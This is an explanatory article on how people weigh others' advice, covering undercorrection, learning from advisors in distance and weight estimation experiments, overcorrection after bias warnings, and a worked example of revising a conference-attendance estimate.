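Letting people choose how much advice to see may reduce undercorrection. When advice was far from their own estimate, students gave it a weight of 0.17 if they could see only one opinion and 0.40 if they could ask for more. These results came from separate experiments with students from different universities, so being able to ask for more may not explain the whole difference.

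Seeing more opinions can also reduce unjustified confidence. Students who saw more opinions were slightly less confident when those opinions varied as much as real ones do, but seeing more made no clear difference when the computer kept the opinions close together.

### Choosing advisors with different sources

Asking advisors where they got their information mainly prevents overshooting and overconfidence. It doesn't reduce undershooting and can increase it, because independent advisors deserve more weight. A judge who finds independent advisors but still gives them a weight of 0.4 will fall further short of the benchmark.

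Changing advisors does not ensure independent advice. In one experiment, Schultze and colleagues gave some students the same advisor throughout and others a new one for each question. Both groups ended up about equally accurate. All the advisors came from one pool of earlier participants, who may have shared many misconceptions about distances.

### Learning from earlier advice

People can benefit from advice even if they give it too little weight, because it can improve their first estimates on later questions. Most experiments miss this benefit, since they measure only how people revise the answer they have just given.

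Schultze and colleagues tested for it by having 189 students estimate distances between European capitals. The students answered 10 questions alone, then 20 more with or without advice. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the true distance.

| Group | First estimates in practice | First estimates once advice had begun | Final estimates once advice had begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 65% | 70% | 71% |
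| Same advisor throughout | 60% | 49% | 44% |
| A new advisor each time | 66% | 46% | 41% |

The improvement in first estimates was statistically significant with changing advisors and narrowly missed significance with a single advisor, but the two groups did not differ significantly.

Students with advice ended up 28 percentage points more accurate than students without it. Only 5 of those points came from revising an answer after seeing advice on that question, and Schultze and colleagues attribute the other 23 to learning. That may slightly overstate the learning, because the group without advice did a little worse after practice. Compared with their own practice round, students with advice improved by about 20 points, and learning still accounts for about three-quarters of that improvement.

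The next experiment asked 132 students to guess the weight of objects such as a hammer without touching them. Their first estimates were off by 84% with the best advisor, 120% with an average one and 199% with no advice. With the worst advisor, they were off by 235%, which was not significantly worse than with no advice.

A third experiment, with 160 students, returned to estimates of distance. Advice from the best advisor reduced the error from about 62% in first estimates to 34% in revised ones, and knowing the advisor's rank did not significantly change the improvement. Advice from the worst advisor again had no clear effect.

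Students mostly learned whether their estimates were generally too high or too low. They improved little at judging which distances were longer. Someone who always guesses too high can correct this after seeing a few sensible numbers, without deciding how much weight to give each one.

Learning therefore reduces the harm from undershooting but does not stop people from undershooting. It may even cause some undershooting, because judges who have already shifted their estimates towards their advisor's may feel that they have taken the advice. Schultze and colleagues suggest this but did not test it. Learning can also go wrong if an advisor is biased but plausible, but the worst advisors in these experiments were so inaccurate that students may have noticed.

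### How a deliberate correction overshoots

The simplest remedy, telling people that they take too little advice, may not work reliably, because warnings about other biases have had very mixed results. In a 1994 review, which Econlib (2010) quotes, the psychologists Timothy Wilson and Nancy Brekke found that warnings sometimes removed a bias and sometimes had no effect. In other studies, people corrected too little or too much.

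One of their examples is priming, in which a recent thought affects a later judgement. People who have just been thinking about kindness supposedly rate a stranger as kinder. If they realise why kindness is on their mind, they may rate the stranger as less kind than they normally would. This example is weaker than it looked in 1994. The FLoRA Replication Atlas, a catalogue of replication attempts, lists two failures to replicate a 1979 study behind the basic priming effect in its entry for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*.

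Duane Wegener and Richard Petty's flexible correction model explains how a warning can have such different effects. To correct a bias, people must look for one, find a possible cause, have a belief about its direction and size, and be willing and able to adjust. They then adjust for the bias they think they have, so they overcorrect if they overestimate it. Correcting for a bias they don't have creates one, and correcting in the wrong direction makes an existing bias worse.

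Petty, Wegener and White (1998) tested this in *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*. In one experiment, 56 students at Ohio State University read strong arguments for a new final exam. The speaker had either praised the university's students or compared them unfavourably with those at a rival university. Some readers had reason to read carefully because the exam might affect them. The others had to memorise a seven-digit number and learned that the exam was ten years away. Before giving their opinions, half the students were warned not to let their feelings about the speaker influence them. The table shows average support for the exam on a scale from −16 to 16.

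| Readers | Likable speaker | Dislikable speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Distracted, no warning | 12.1 | 6.0 |
| Careful, no warning | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Both groups combined, with warning | 9.3 | 11.6 |

Careful readers had almost no bias to correct, but they responded to the warning much as distracted readers did. As a result, the speaker who had insulted them became more persuasive than the one who had praised them.

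The experiment had only about seven students per combination of conditions. Petty and colleagues analysed some sessions separately because Ohio State had just lost an important football game to the rival university. Students in those sessions did not correct at all. The FLoRA Replication Atlas page *Studies published in the 1990s* has no entry for the experiment, and the catalogue's journal page has none for Wegener and Petty's 1995 paper on the model. The catalogue may be incomplete, but without a known replication, the experiment is better evidence that overshooting can happen than that it is common.

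Larger studies suggest that warnings usually have little effect. *Reducing Social Judgment Biases May Require Identifying the Potential Source of Bias* (Axt, Casola and Nosek, 2019) describes seven preregistered studies in which more than 7,000 people chose applicants for an honour society. Asking them to avoid a specific bias, such as favouring attractive applicants, reduced that bias only slightly (a correlation of 0.095). More general warnings didn't reliably reduce bias.

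Specific instructions may work better than general ones. In *A contest study to reduce attractiveness-based discrimination in social judgment*, Roy, Jaeger and colleagues (2024) tested 30 ways to reduce this bias on more than 20,000 people, and four worked. The most effective mostly gave people a concrete strategy for focusing on relevant information. This research concerns selecting applicants, but it suggests that telling people to "check the advisor's last ten estimates" would be more useful than telling them to "be open to advice".

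### Deferring to everyone

Suppose someone reads that people ignore advice and decides to defer to every advisor. He has been giving advice a weight of 0.4, slightly too little for an advisor as good as he is. But he believes he has been giving it almost none, so he adds 0.5 and ends up at 0.9. The table shows the result if his own typical error is 10 and the advisors' errors are independent of his.

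| Advisor's typical error | Benchmark weight | His error at a weight of 0.4 | His error at a weight of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 7.2 | 9.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 10.0 | 18.0 |

His new habit helps only with the best advisor. With an equally good one, he has turned a small undercorrection into a large overcorrection.

He mistakenly treated a finding about people in general as a measurement of himself. He could instead look up some of his past revisions and calculate the weight he gave each advisor. If he often kept his first estimate but moved about halfway when he revised, he should take advice from advisors as good as he is more often, without moving further each time. If he gave good and bad advisors the same weight, he should give the good ones more and the bad ones less.

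### A worked revision

A woman organising a conference wants to know how many people will come. She makes her own estimate and then asks two colleagues.

| What she does | What she has to judge |
|---|---|
| Writes down 300 before asking anyone | What her own information suggests |
| Looks up her past estimates, which were typically off by 60 | Whether those events were similar to this one |
| Hears 390 and 410, learns that both colleagues used the same registration figures, and treats them as one advisor who said 400 | How much their information overlaps |
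| Looks up their past estimates, which were typically off by 45 | Whether their record applies to this event |
| Looks for anything that all three of them may have overlooked, and finds nothing | Whether her errors are independent of theirs |
| Gives the advice a weight of 60² / (60² + 45²) = 0.64 and moves to 364 | Nothing new, because this is arithmetic |
| Gives a 90% range of 305 to 423 | Whether past errors show how uncertain this estimate is |

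She doesn't need to know her colleagues' accuracy exactly. If their typical error is really 60 instead of 45, the best weight is 0.5, but using 0.64 raises the typical error of her revised estimate only from 42 to 44.

Missing the overlap would hurt her range more than her estimate. If she treated her colleagues as independent, she would move her estimate to 378 and give a 90% range of 332 to 424. Her typical error would rise only from 36 to about 38, but the range would contain the true number only 78% of the time.

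If 340 people come, her final estimate was off by 24, her first by 40 and her colleagues' shared figure by 60. She can't tell from one event whether 0.64 was the right weight, but she should still write down all three errors each time. After 20 conferences, she will have a much better idea of how far to move toward her colleagues' figure.
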